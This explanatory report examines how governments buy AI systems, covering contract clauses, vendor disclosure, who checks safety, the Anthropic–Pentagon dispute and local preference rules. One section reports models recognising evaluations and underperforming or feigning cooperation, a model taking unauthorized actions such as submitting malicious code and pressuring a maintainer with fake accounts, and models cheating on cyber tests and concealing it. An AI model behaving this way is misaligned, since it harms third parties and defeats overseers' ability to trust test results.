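The full set follows the EU's AI Act closely. The supplier must identify and reduce the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. It must also meet agreed levels of accuracy and cybersecurity, and help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected. Some of these duties, such as managing risks from the start, go further than GSA's clause, which mainly requires suppliers to report changes and cooperate with tests.

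Under the AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on what the buyer uses it for. A model is high-risk when it decides on benefits but usually not when it drafts a mayor's speeches. Classifying systems by use makes sense for errors and discrimination, since a wrong benefits decision hurts someone directly. It is less suited to severe misuse, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon has that ability whatever the buyer uses it for. The Act deals with such dangers in separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

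Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, puts the main duties on government departments. A department assigns each system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside expert review. If the system contains proprietary software, the department must secure the right to access and test it, and to let outside auditors examine it. Such inspections may find problems that a questionnaire would miss. But the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, so it mostly doesn't apply to a general assistant that an official uses to write emails or code.

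Britain has asked for even less. Government guidance from 2024 gives purchasers optional questions about whether suppliers used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Purchasers collect the answers for information and don't score them, so better safeguards don't help a supplier win the contract.

### What the requirements protect

The table sorts the main requirements by purpose. It leaves out terms on domestic origin and terms, such as suspension, that only enforce other duties. The GSA clause's testing right and seven-day notice appear twice because each serves two purposes.

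| Purpose | Requirement | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Delete agency data and custom models when the contract ends | GSA clause | Binding |
| Data protection | Limit service providers' access to agency data to what the contract needs | GSA clause | Binding |
| Data protection | Don't train commercial models on non-public agency data without consent | M-25-22 | Binding on agencies, through contracts |
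| Accuracy and neutrality | Make reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective | GSA clause | Binding |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Let the government test for bias, truthfulness and ideological content | GSA clause | Binding |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Report changes that increase bias or reduce truthfulness | GSA clause | Binding |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Offer a trial of a replacement model | GSA clause | Binding, reasonable efforts only |
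| Accuracy and neutrality | Follow the "unbiased AI" principles and supply documents | M-26-04 | Binding on agencies, through contracts |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Use suitable training data and meet agreed accuracy levels | EU model clauses | Voluntary for buyers |
| Security | Obtain security approval for cloud services | US FedRAMP programme | Binding for federal cloud services |
| Security | Protect the system against attack | EU model clauses | Voluntary for buyers |
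| Model safety | Let the government test for safety | GSA clause | Binding |
| Model safety | Report changes that weaken guardrails | GSA clause | Binding |
| Model safety | Test and assess high-impact systems before use | M-25-21 | Binding on agencies |
| Model safety | Disclose generative AI so that the buyer can assess its risk | California | Binding |
| Model safety | Manage the system's risks and allow human oversight | EU model clauses | Voluntary for buyers |
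| Model safety | Give the buyer and its auditors access to proprietary components | Canada | Binding on departments, through contracts |
| Company-wide risk management | Maintain a quality management system | EU model clauses | Voluntary for buyers |
| Company-wide risk management | Explain policies and safeguards against misuse | California | Recommendations ordered |

Most of these terms protect the buyer, its data or the people its decisions affect. These are legitimate aims that a benefits agency should not neglect, but very few of the terms address the severe risks of capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, theft of the model, or an AI system that evades human control. GSA's nine-page March draft has several pages on who owns and may use data, but the word "safety" appears only twice, once in the duty to report weaker guardrails and once in the list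 of things the government may test for.

The six entries under model safety are also weaker than they look. The duty to report weakened guardrails applies only if the model has guardrails, and GSA doesn't specify any, so a developer that never had a filter for biological weapons has nothing to report. The testing right could cover dangerous capabilities, but the government doesn't have to use it. Most of the rest deal with harm from a particular use, such as a wrongly refused benefit. An agency could follow every binding rule in the table and still buy a model whose developer had never tested it for dangerous capabilities.

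The existing terms could spread quite easily to private customers. A developer that gives agencies 30 days to try a replacement model and prompt notice of weaker guardrails can give banks the same at little extra cost, and banks would like both. Theft protection and longer testing before release would cost a frontier developer far more, and no government in the table requires either as a condition of sale.

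## Can a public buyer tell whether an AI system is safe?

An agency that made longer safety testing a condition of sale would still have to find out whether the vendor had tested the model properly. If the agency can only ask, a vendor that tested for two weeks can describe its work in much the same words as one that tested for ten, and can charge less. A requirement that is poorly checked can therefore favour the less careful bidder.

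An agency can easily check a chatbot's answers about opening hours, but not how hard the developer looked for ways to make the model help with a cyberattack. Two papers on the economics of contracts explain how suppliers tend to respond when buyers can check only part of what they want.

### Cutting what the contract doesn't mention

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a contractor and when it should do the work itself. They start from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything that matters about a service. In their model, a manager can work on raising quality or cutting costs, and cutting costs usually lowers quality. A government employee needs approval for either change, but a private contractor can cut costs without approval as long as it keeps to the contract.

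Suppose a contractor puts effort worth e dollars into cutting costs, which saves c(e) and lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). The net benefit to society is c(e) − b(e) − e, but the contractor maximizes c(e) − e because it doesn't bear the loss of quality. It therefore cuts costs too much.

Suppose a benefits agency's contract says only that the vendor must test each new version of its chatbot for harmful answers. The vendor has been paying experienced people to do this. It now spends $500,000 on an automated test that saves $800,000 by replacing most of them. The automated test misses some faults, which cost claimants $600,000. The vendor gains $300,000 without breaking the contract, but the vendor and claimants together lose $300,000.

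The paper's main application is prisons. A company called ESMOR ran a detention centre in New Jersey under a federal contract that specified the types of workers it should hire. The contract still allowed it to hire guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. ESMOR also ignored the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service didn't do all it could to enforce them. In June 1995 a riot broke out, and the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

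Hart and colleagues are more optimistic about buying weapons, because a government can write precise performance requirements and test against them. It can do the same for parts of an AI purchase, such as the system's accuracy on benefit rules. Preventing misuse is more like limiting a prison guard's use of force. Nobody can describe every situation in advance, so accreditation standards restrict force to cases such as "justifiable self-defense."

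The model assumes that the supplier has no other customers, but an AI developer has millions and could lose many of them after a public failure. That risk gives the agency some protection against faults that other customers would notice, but less against rare faults or those that mainly hurt people who are not customers.

### Working for the score

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Paying for results makes people work harder, but it also moves their effort towards whatever the employer measures. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should reward results on other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention, and sometimes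 a flat wage works best.

Suppose an agency gives up to 10 points for a model's score on a published list of dangerous requests that it should refuse. The vendor has 100 days of safety work to allocate. It had planned to spend 50 on refusals and 50 on how its AI agent behaves when it works alone for hours, which the agency doesn't score. To earn more points, it instead spends 90 on refusals and 10 on the agent. The model's score rises from 92 to 98 percent, but the product may well be less safe.

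This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same staff. If work on refusals also made the agent more reliable, the points would improve both. But when the tasks compete, there is a case against rewarding vendors for exceeding a minimum, as the American recycled-materials programme does. A vendor that earns nothing for going from 92 to 98 percent has more time for problems that the agency can't measure, although it may keep the savings as profit instead.

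### What vendors write about themselves

Many agencies rely on asking vendors about their systems. The GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members, has a common fact sheet for vendors with 23 open questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two reviewers scored the answers on a three-point scale, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

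Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for and where it shouldn't be used, and 16 of the 39 got top marks for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. More than half (21) gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Vendors that gave numbers often said little about the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had tested on a publicly available dataset, so an agency couldn't compare two products.

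The interviews suggest several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the fact sheets, so some vendors treated them as advertising. Others worried that competitors would get their methods through public-records requests. Many build on another company's model and don't know how that company trained it. The coalition mostly checks that answers are complete, so each agency has to judge their quality for itself.

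The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, and a vendor with poor answers may still have a good product. The vendors interviewed were small, with at most 200 staff. Frontier developers publish much longer documents that include safety test results, though they too choose which tests to run and report. The fact sheets still helped in a way the scores don't measure, because officials could follow up on vague answers. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the fact sheets to start a conversation and advise the coalition against basing a quality certificate on them alone.

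### Who reads the answers

Better answers would help only if someone in the agency could interpret them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). One privacy specialist said that her department might ask vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits data, but had no way of knowing whether the reported value was good. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

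These cities acquired most of their AI without a formal competition. Employees used free tools, bought cheap subscriptions with a purchasing card, accepted donations or joined another government's contract. Vendors whose products arrive in these ways don't have to answer the safety questions a city puts in a request for proposals.

Reviewers needed authority as well as knowledge. One official refused to buy from a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary", because her city's policy required an AI review and did not allow that answer. Reviewers in other cities had no power to stop a purchase, and many products that fell short were bought anyway. The study was small and over-represented large cities, which probably have more specialists than most.

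A checklist doesn't solve the shortage of expertise. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied Canada's directive and a World Economic Forum checklist, and spoke to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that a checklist can help experts remember what to examine but can't give general civil servants the expertise they lack.

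A tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still discriminate. Suppose one that predicts reoffending is wrong about 10 percent of black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants, but mostly errs by calling harmless black defendants dangerous and dangerous white defendants harmless. It could pass an official's check for equal accuracy, so the official has to know to ask which kind of error it makes for each group. Researchers at a Harvard laboratory also looked for ways to satisfy the World Economic Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of their methods involved reading a requirement narrowly. For instance, a vendor could say its algorithm was too complex to explain, even if a simple one would have been just as accurate.

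General-purpose models are even harder to assess. Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a face-matching tool has an error rate because each match is either right or wrong. A model that summarizes a witness statement can get every fact right and still mislead by leaving something out. They want police forces to pause operational use of such models until there is better evidence. Their argument is much stronger for the general assistants that governments now give to their whole staff than for narrow uses, such as a chatbot that answers only questions about benefit rules.

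### Who else could do the checking

Some of the city employees wanted someone else to vet products. Governments already rely on independent laboratories for goods such as water treatment chemicals. Royall (2025) wrote in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that AI had no such system of laboratories and certificates. Auditors do certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that certificate covers a company's procedures and doesn't show that a particular model is safe. People who can test frontier models are probably even scarcer than the cybersecurity assessors that CMMC needed.

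Royall led a team in San Antonio that tested products itself in nearly 30 pilots and found that algorithms trained on closed campuses in distant cities often failed in San Antonio. A national laboratory might have missed these failures because they appeared only where the city meant to use the products. But few cities could run 30 pilots, and even San Antonio lacked the leverage to make vendors accept requirements based on the results.

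Government evaluators have more expertise, but they examine a few models, while agencies buy thousands of products built on them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organization inside a government department, tests advanced models. According to Forkast, the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 after safety evaluations under a voluntary framework.

Their results aren't guarantees either. Relins and Birks cite a 2024 AISI statement that evaluations couldn't provide confident assurance of a system's safety, and in October 2026 the institute was still publishing guidance on gaps in evaluation (Daws, 2026). Even so, a government could require an evaluation of this kind before it buys a frontier model. There are few such models, so the evaluators could probably keep up, and every agency could use the same result.

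Standards for buying AI are further along. IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE, covers how a public body defines the problem, assesses vendors and products, negotiates the contract and monitors the result. This should help agencies ask better questions, but they still need people who can judge the answers.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It puts more of the burden of proof on the vendor, and operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. A vendor might argue that its chatbot won't cause anyone to lose a benefit they are owed, because it answers 99 percent of the agency's test questions correctly, it can't change a claim, and an official reviews every refused claim. The agency can then challenge each step. Madalina Nicolai proposed safety cases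 for AI procurement in a 2024 student project, but they are not yet a routine part of buying AI. Judging one may take more expertise than filling in a checklist.

All these checks go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest contract terms that require tests with typical users before launch, the buyer's approval for model updates, and monitoring afterwards. They haven't tried these terms in a real purchase. American agencies already have a right to test under the GSA clause, but someone has to do the testing. Staff in one of Johnson's cities had to invent their own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor supplied no evaluations.

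Some repeat testing can be cheap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a test in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations, with identifying details removed. A benefits agency could do the same with 2,000 old questions from claimants whenever its vendor offered an update. It would also need to add questions when the benefit rules changed because, as Zick and colleagues note, an unchanged model can start to fail when the cases it handles change.

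### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen once programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected an official test. AI models can also learn to behave differently during tests, without anyone programming them to. According to O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can very reliably distinguish tests from real use, and some respond by underperforming or by seeming more cooperative than they are. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended.

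It is hard to know how often this happens. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, Forkast reported. The newer model may have noticed the tests less often or only mentioned them less often.

A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The evaluators had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world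 harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. A vendor therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad test result by saying that the model knew it was a test.

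A buyer that sees only a model's final test score can't tell whether the model solved the task or cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't disclose it when asked.

More realistic tests help because models are less likely to recognise them and behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Building such scenarios takes specialists, and later models may recognise them as tests. Whether a model can recognise a test matters little for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, since it is unlikely to answer them differently in a test. It matters much more for AI agents with access to government systems, and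 for the rare but serious misbehaviour that a frontier safety requirement would aim to prevent.

### What a poor disclosure is still worth

Even an incomplete disclosure puts the vendor's claims in writing, which can create liability and a record for later buyers. Hart and colleagues describe a similar effect in prisons. Accreditation standards often require a prison to have written rules without specifying their content, yet inmates can complain or sue when staff break them. An agency that makes a vendor's fact sheet part of the contract can likewise act if the figures are false. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from contractors that knowingly deceive it, and the Justice Department has used it against companies that misstated their cybersecurity.

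Disclosure can also help without the threat of a lawsuit. One vendor told a city about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its policy to avoid using them where they were inaccurate. Zick and colleagues favour publishing assessments because outsiders can then catch problems the agency's experts missed.

But liability works best for specific claims. An agency can show that a figure of 90 percent is false, but it would struggle to show that a promise of "thoughtful design" is. Vendors that fear being sued therefore have a reason to stay vague, and the vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed said legal concerns already limited what they shared. An agency can discourage vagueness by asking for numbers, naming the test, and rejecting bids that leave the answer blank. It could also let vendors give sensitive details in confidence, though outsiders would then learn less.

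Liability also comes after the harm, and only if someone discovers the false statement and the agency acts on it. That may be enough for a chatbot that gives wrong advice about benefits, because the agency can repay claimants and recover the money from the vendor. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, no payment could make up for failing to check the model properly before the sale.

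## Can government buying weaken safety limits?

Governments can also use their purchasing power to weaken safety limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its remaining limits on how the military could use Claude. It wanted an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's usage policy. Anthropic refused, and the dispute led to two conflicting court rulings.

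### From agreement to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

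In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, traded draft contract language by email.

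On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum, he told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman points out that the second instruction could cover refusals built into a model as well as contract terms. Hegseth added that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite behave as intended.

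Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which someone might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days after the meeting.

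On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal notice arrived on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

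### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the department. The published parts of the contract allow any lawful use and refer to existing laws and department policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules "as they exist today".

Anthropic had wanted bans that didn't depend on what the law allowed. If the department's lawyers concluded that it could legally buy the phone-location records of a million Americans and have a model search them, Anthropic's terms would still forbid it. Under the agreement OpenAI first announced, the department could probably go ahead unless a court found that its lawyers were wrong.

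The announcement was unpopular. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been "rushed". By March 2 he had announced an amendment that, "consistent with applicable laws", bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans within the United States. OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

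Tillipman doubts the amendment adds much. She reads "consistent with applicable laws" as leaving the interpretation to the government. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because a model might produce information about particular Americans as a by-product of another task, and officials could say they hadn't intended it.

OpenAI's technical controls may matter more than its wording, because a filter can block a use before it happens. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its filters and monitoring, and have security-cleared staff involved. It may therefore have kept more practical control than Anthropic, which had stricter wording but no way to see whether the military was following it. But it is unclear what happens if a filter blocks something lawful, and Hegseth's memorandum suggests the department would want the filter removed. Altman told employees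 he hoped the government would put up with OpenAI's safety systems because its models were the best. He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

### Who should decide?

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress and the courts can restrain him in the meantime, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could set conditions beyond those in the law, a commander would need to know which company's model was in use before deciding whether an operation was allowed.

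The department also has to know that its equipment will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A missile defence that depended on a company executive answering the phone would be unreliable. Dropping the contract terms wouldn't fully solve this, because a developer also trains limits into its models, and a model might refuse an order in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying something missions depend on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

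Anthropic's best argument is that a product may not be able to do a lawful task safely. A manufacturer that knows its crane fails above ten tonnes shouldn't sell it for lifting fifteen, even though lifting fifteen tonnes is legal. Amodei told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

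The reliability argument fits weapons better than surveillance. If a later model could identify targets more accurately than soldiers do, much of Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons ban would disappear. But a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier and therefore more worrying. Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A developer has no special expertise in that moral and political judgment, but it doesn't need any to decline a sale it thinks is wrong.

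The department can refuse to buy a restricted model, and Anthropic can refuse to sell an unrestricted one. If they had stopped there, Anthropic would have lost its defence agreement with little publicity. The lawsuits concerned what the government did beyond choosing another supplier.

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 could exclude a company from all federal contracts, as Lawfare explains. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco.

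In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27, 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Congress was worried about hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly stated the terms on which it would sell.

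The department's factual case was weak. In the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once it is on the military's systems, and the department tests every new version before approving it. In court the government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that any AI model is hard to inspect and that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Lin found that difficult to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to declare Claude essential, or with the government's later talks about working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

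Lin also struck down the president's ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had conceded that Hegseth had no authority to issue that order. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they had already told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

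The judgment leaves the department's ordinary purchasing power intact. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, so it can still require vendors to allow "any lawful use" and reject those that refuse.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes their reasoning. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that the department had "ample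 support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

The majority sided with Hegseth, who had warned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail, Reuters reported. Katsas and Rao thought the president and the secretary, not judges, should weigh that danger against others. They also rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, the department had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the department considered essential, not over the company's opinions on regulating AI. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

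The majority's concern is harder to dismiss than Michael's original one. Even without a secret off-switch, a model could fail at a bad moment because its training may lead it to refuse. The department's tests make this less likely but can't rule it out. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If the majority was relying on that episode, it is weak evidence of how the military's own version would behave.

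The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She had already criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, her dissent was based on the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She evidently thought that Anthropic fell outside it. The definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an adversary. This wording may partly explain why the courts disagreed.

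The decision may not last. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might get them excluded. By November 20 the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

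For now, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies but not to the Defense Department. MeriTalk reported the same split in April, after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case.

### What a contract can't settle

Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should answer such questions, rather than leaving them to contracts between the government and individual vendors. OpenAI's terms show why. The company and the government negotiated them in a few days, published only parts of them, and revised them through a chief executive's social media posts after a public outcry. Another vendor's terms may differ completely.

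Contract limits are also hard to enforce against a government. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that thinks an agency has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek compensation later, after a prohibited use such as surveillance has already happened. Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement outside the normal purchasing rules. Under these, the vendor has only the dispute rights it negotiated. If the model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir's Maven system, the developer may depend on that company's contract as well as its own.

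A vendor could end the agreement, but that would withdraw the model from every use, and would come only after the disputed use had begun. The government might also block the withdrawal. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

Her criticism is persuasive about who should ultimately set these rules, but it is less helpful to a vendor that must decide what to sell this year, while Congress has set none. A weak contractual ban at least forces officials to argue that a use falls outside it. Her objections also apply less to a standard clause that the government publishes in draft and offers to every vendor on the same terms.

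### Why loosening can be easier than tightening

The department needed only one developer with a good enough model to accept "any lawful use". Once one does, a more cautious rival that refuses loses the contract without preventing the use it objects to, which makes refusing harder to justify to investors. Competition would also help a government that wanted stricter safety terms, since it could buy from whichever good vendor agreed first.

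But a buyer that wants fewer limits has some practical advantages. It can check within minutes whether a model still refuses a request, whereas a buyer that wants more safety testing has to rely heavily on the vendor's account of it. Deleting a line from a usage policy also takes no engineering and delays no release. Removing refusals trained into a model is harder, and loosening terms can hurt a vendor in other ways, as OpenAI found when its users and employees objected. The General Services Administration, a civilian buyer, included a similar term in its March draft but later dropped it.

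The government put far more pressure on Anthropic than any government has applied to promote AI safety, yet the company kept both bans. The government could replace Anthropic but couldn't change its terms, and even replacing it was awkward, as the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran after the designation. A developer that strongly opposed a safety requirement might likewise give up the government's business and keep its practices.

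The dispute also does not show that any vendor loosened its models for other customers. The military already had its own version of Claude and its own usage policy, so Anthropic could have accepted the department's terms without changing anything it sold to a bank or a hospital. Separate government versions reduce a public buyer's effect on the rest of the market, whether that buyer wants more safety or fewer limits.

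## What do local preference rules cost, and what do they achieve?

Governments favoured domestic suppliers long before they bought AI. The United States passed the Buy American Act in 1933 to protect jobs during the Great Depression, and many other countries have adopted some form of local preference. Some governments now apply it to AI and cloud services, but most of the evidence on its costs comes from older markets such as roads, timber and solar panels.

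### Four ways to favour a domestic bidder

The mildest local preference rule is a price preference. The buyer adds a percentage to foreign bids when comparing them but pays the winner the price it bid. With a 6 percent preference, a foreign bid of $100,000 counts as $106,000, so a domestic firm can win at $105,000. *Government procurement and international trade* (McAfee and McMillan, 1989) reports that in the 1980s the United States used 6 percent for most purchases and 50 percent for military ones, while Canada used 10 percent and Australia 20 percent. American civilian agencies now add 20 or 30 percent, depending on the size of the domestic bidder.

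A set-aside reserves certain contracts for a favoured group, such as small firms, while a ban excludes foreign suppliers altogether. Governments can also get much the same result less openly. McAfee and McMillan describe European and Japanese buyers who left little time for bids or wrote technical requirements that foreign firms could hardly meet.

A local content requirement concerns where a product's parts or value come from. The Buy American Act combines such a requirement with a price preference. To count as domestic, a manufactured product must be made in the United States, and American components have traditionally had to make up more than half of its component costs. The government is raising that share in stages to 75 percent by 2029. A car built in Ohio can pass this test even if some of its parts are French, but a car built in France can't. The Act doesn't cover services, and agencies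 can get a waiver if domestic products are unavailable or unreasonably expensive.

Governments use the same tools to help small firms, poor regions and businesses owned by women or minorities. In 1984 a US government commission counted about 80 social and economic programmes that affected federal purchasing. Much of the best evidence on preferences comes from these programmes, especially those for small firms.

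### The hidden tax in a content rule

*The theory of domestic content protection and content preference* (Grossman, 1981) showed that a local content requirement is equivalent to a combination of more familiar trade policies. In the simplest case, it works like a tax on foreign parts that pays for a subsidy on domestic ones.

Suppose a bus needs 100 identical parts, which cost $10 each from abroad and $14 each at home. A manufacturer free to choose would import them all for $1,000. If the government requires half of them to be domestic, the manufacturer pays $1,200, or $12 per part on average. The result is the same as if the government put a $2 tax on each foreign part to fund a $2 subsidy for each domestic part. Both kinds would then cost $12, and the $100 collected on 50 foreign parts would cover the subsidy on 50 domestic ones.

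In *Trade Restraints, Intermediate Goods, and World Market Conditions*, Lambson (1988) writes the average price as kP + (1 − k)P*, where k is the required domestic share, P is the domestic price and P* is the world price. The implied tax on each foreign part is therefore k(P − P*), and the implied subsidy on each domestic part is (1 − k)(P − P*).

If the government raises the share to 75 percent, domestic suppliers have to make more parts and will probably charge more for them. If the domestic price rises to $16, the average price rises to $14.50 and the implied tax on each foreign part rises from $2 to $4.50. The size of that tax depends on how easily suppliers can expand and how easily manufacturers can make do with fewer parts, so legislators don't choose it when they set the share. The tax never appears in a budget, because the buyer pays it through the price of the bus.

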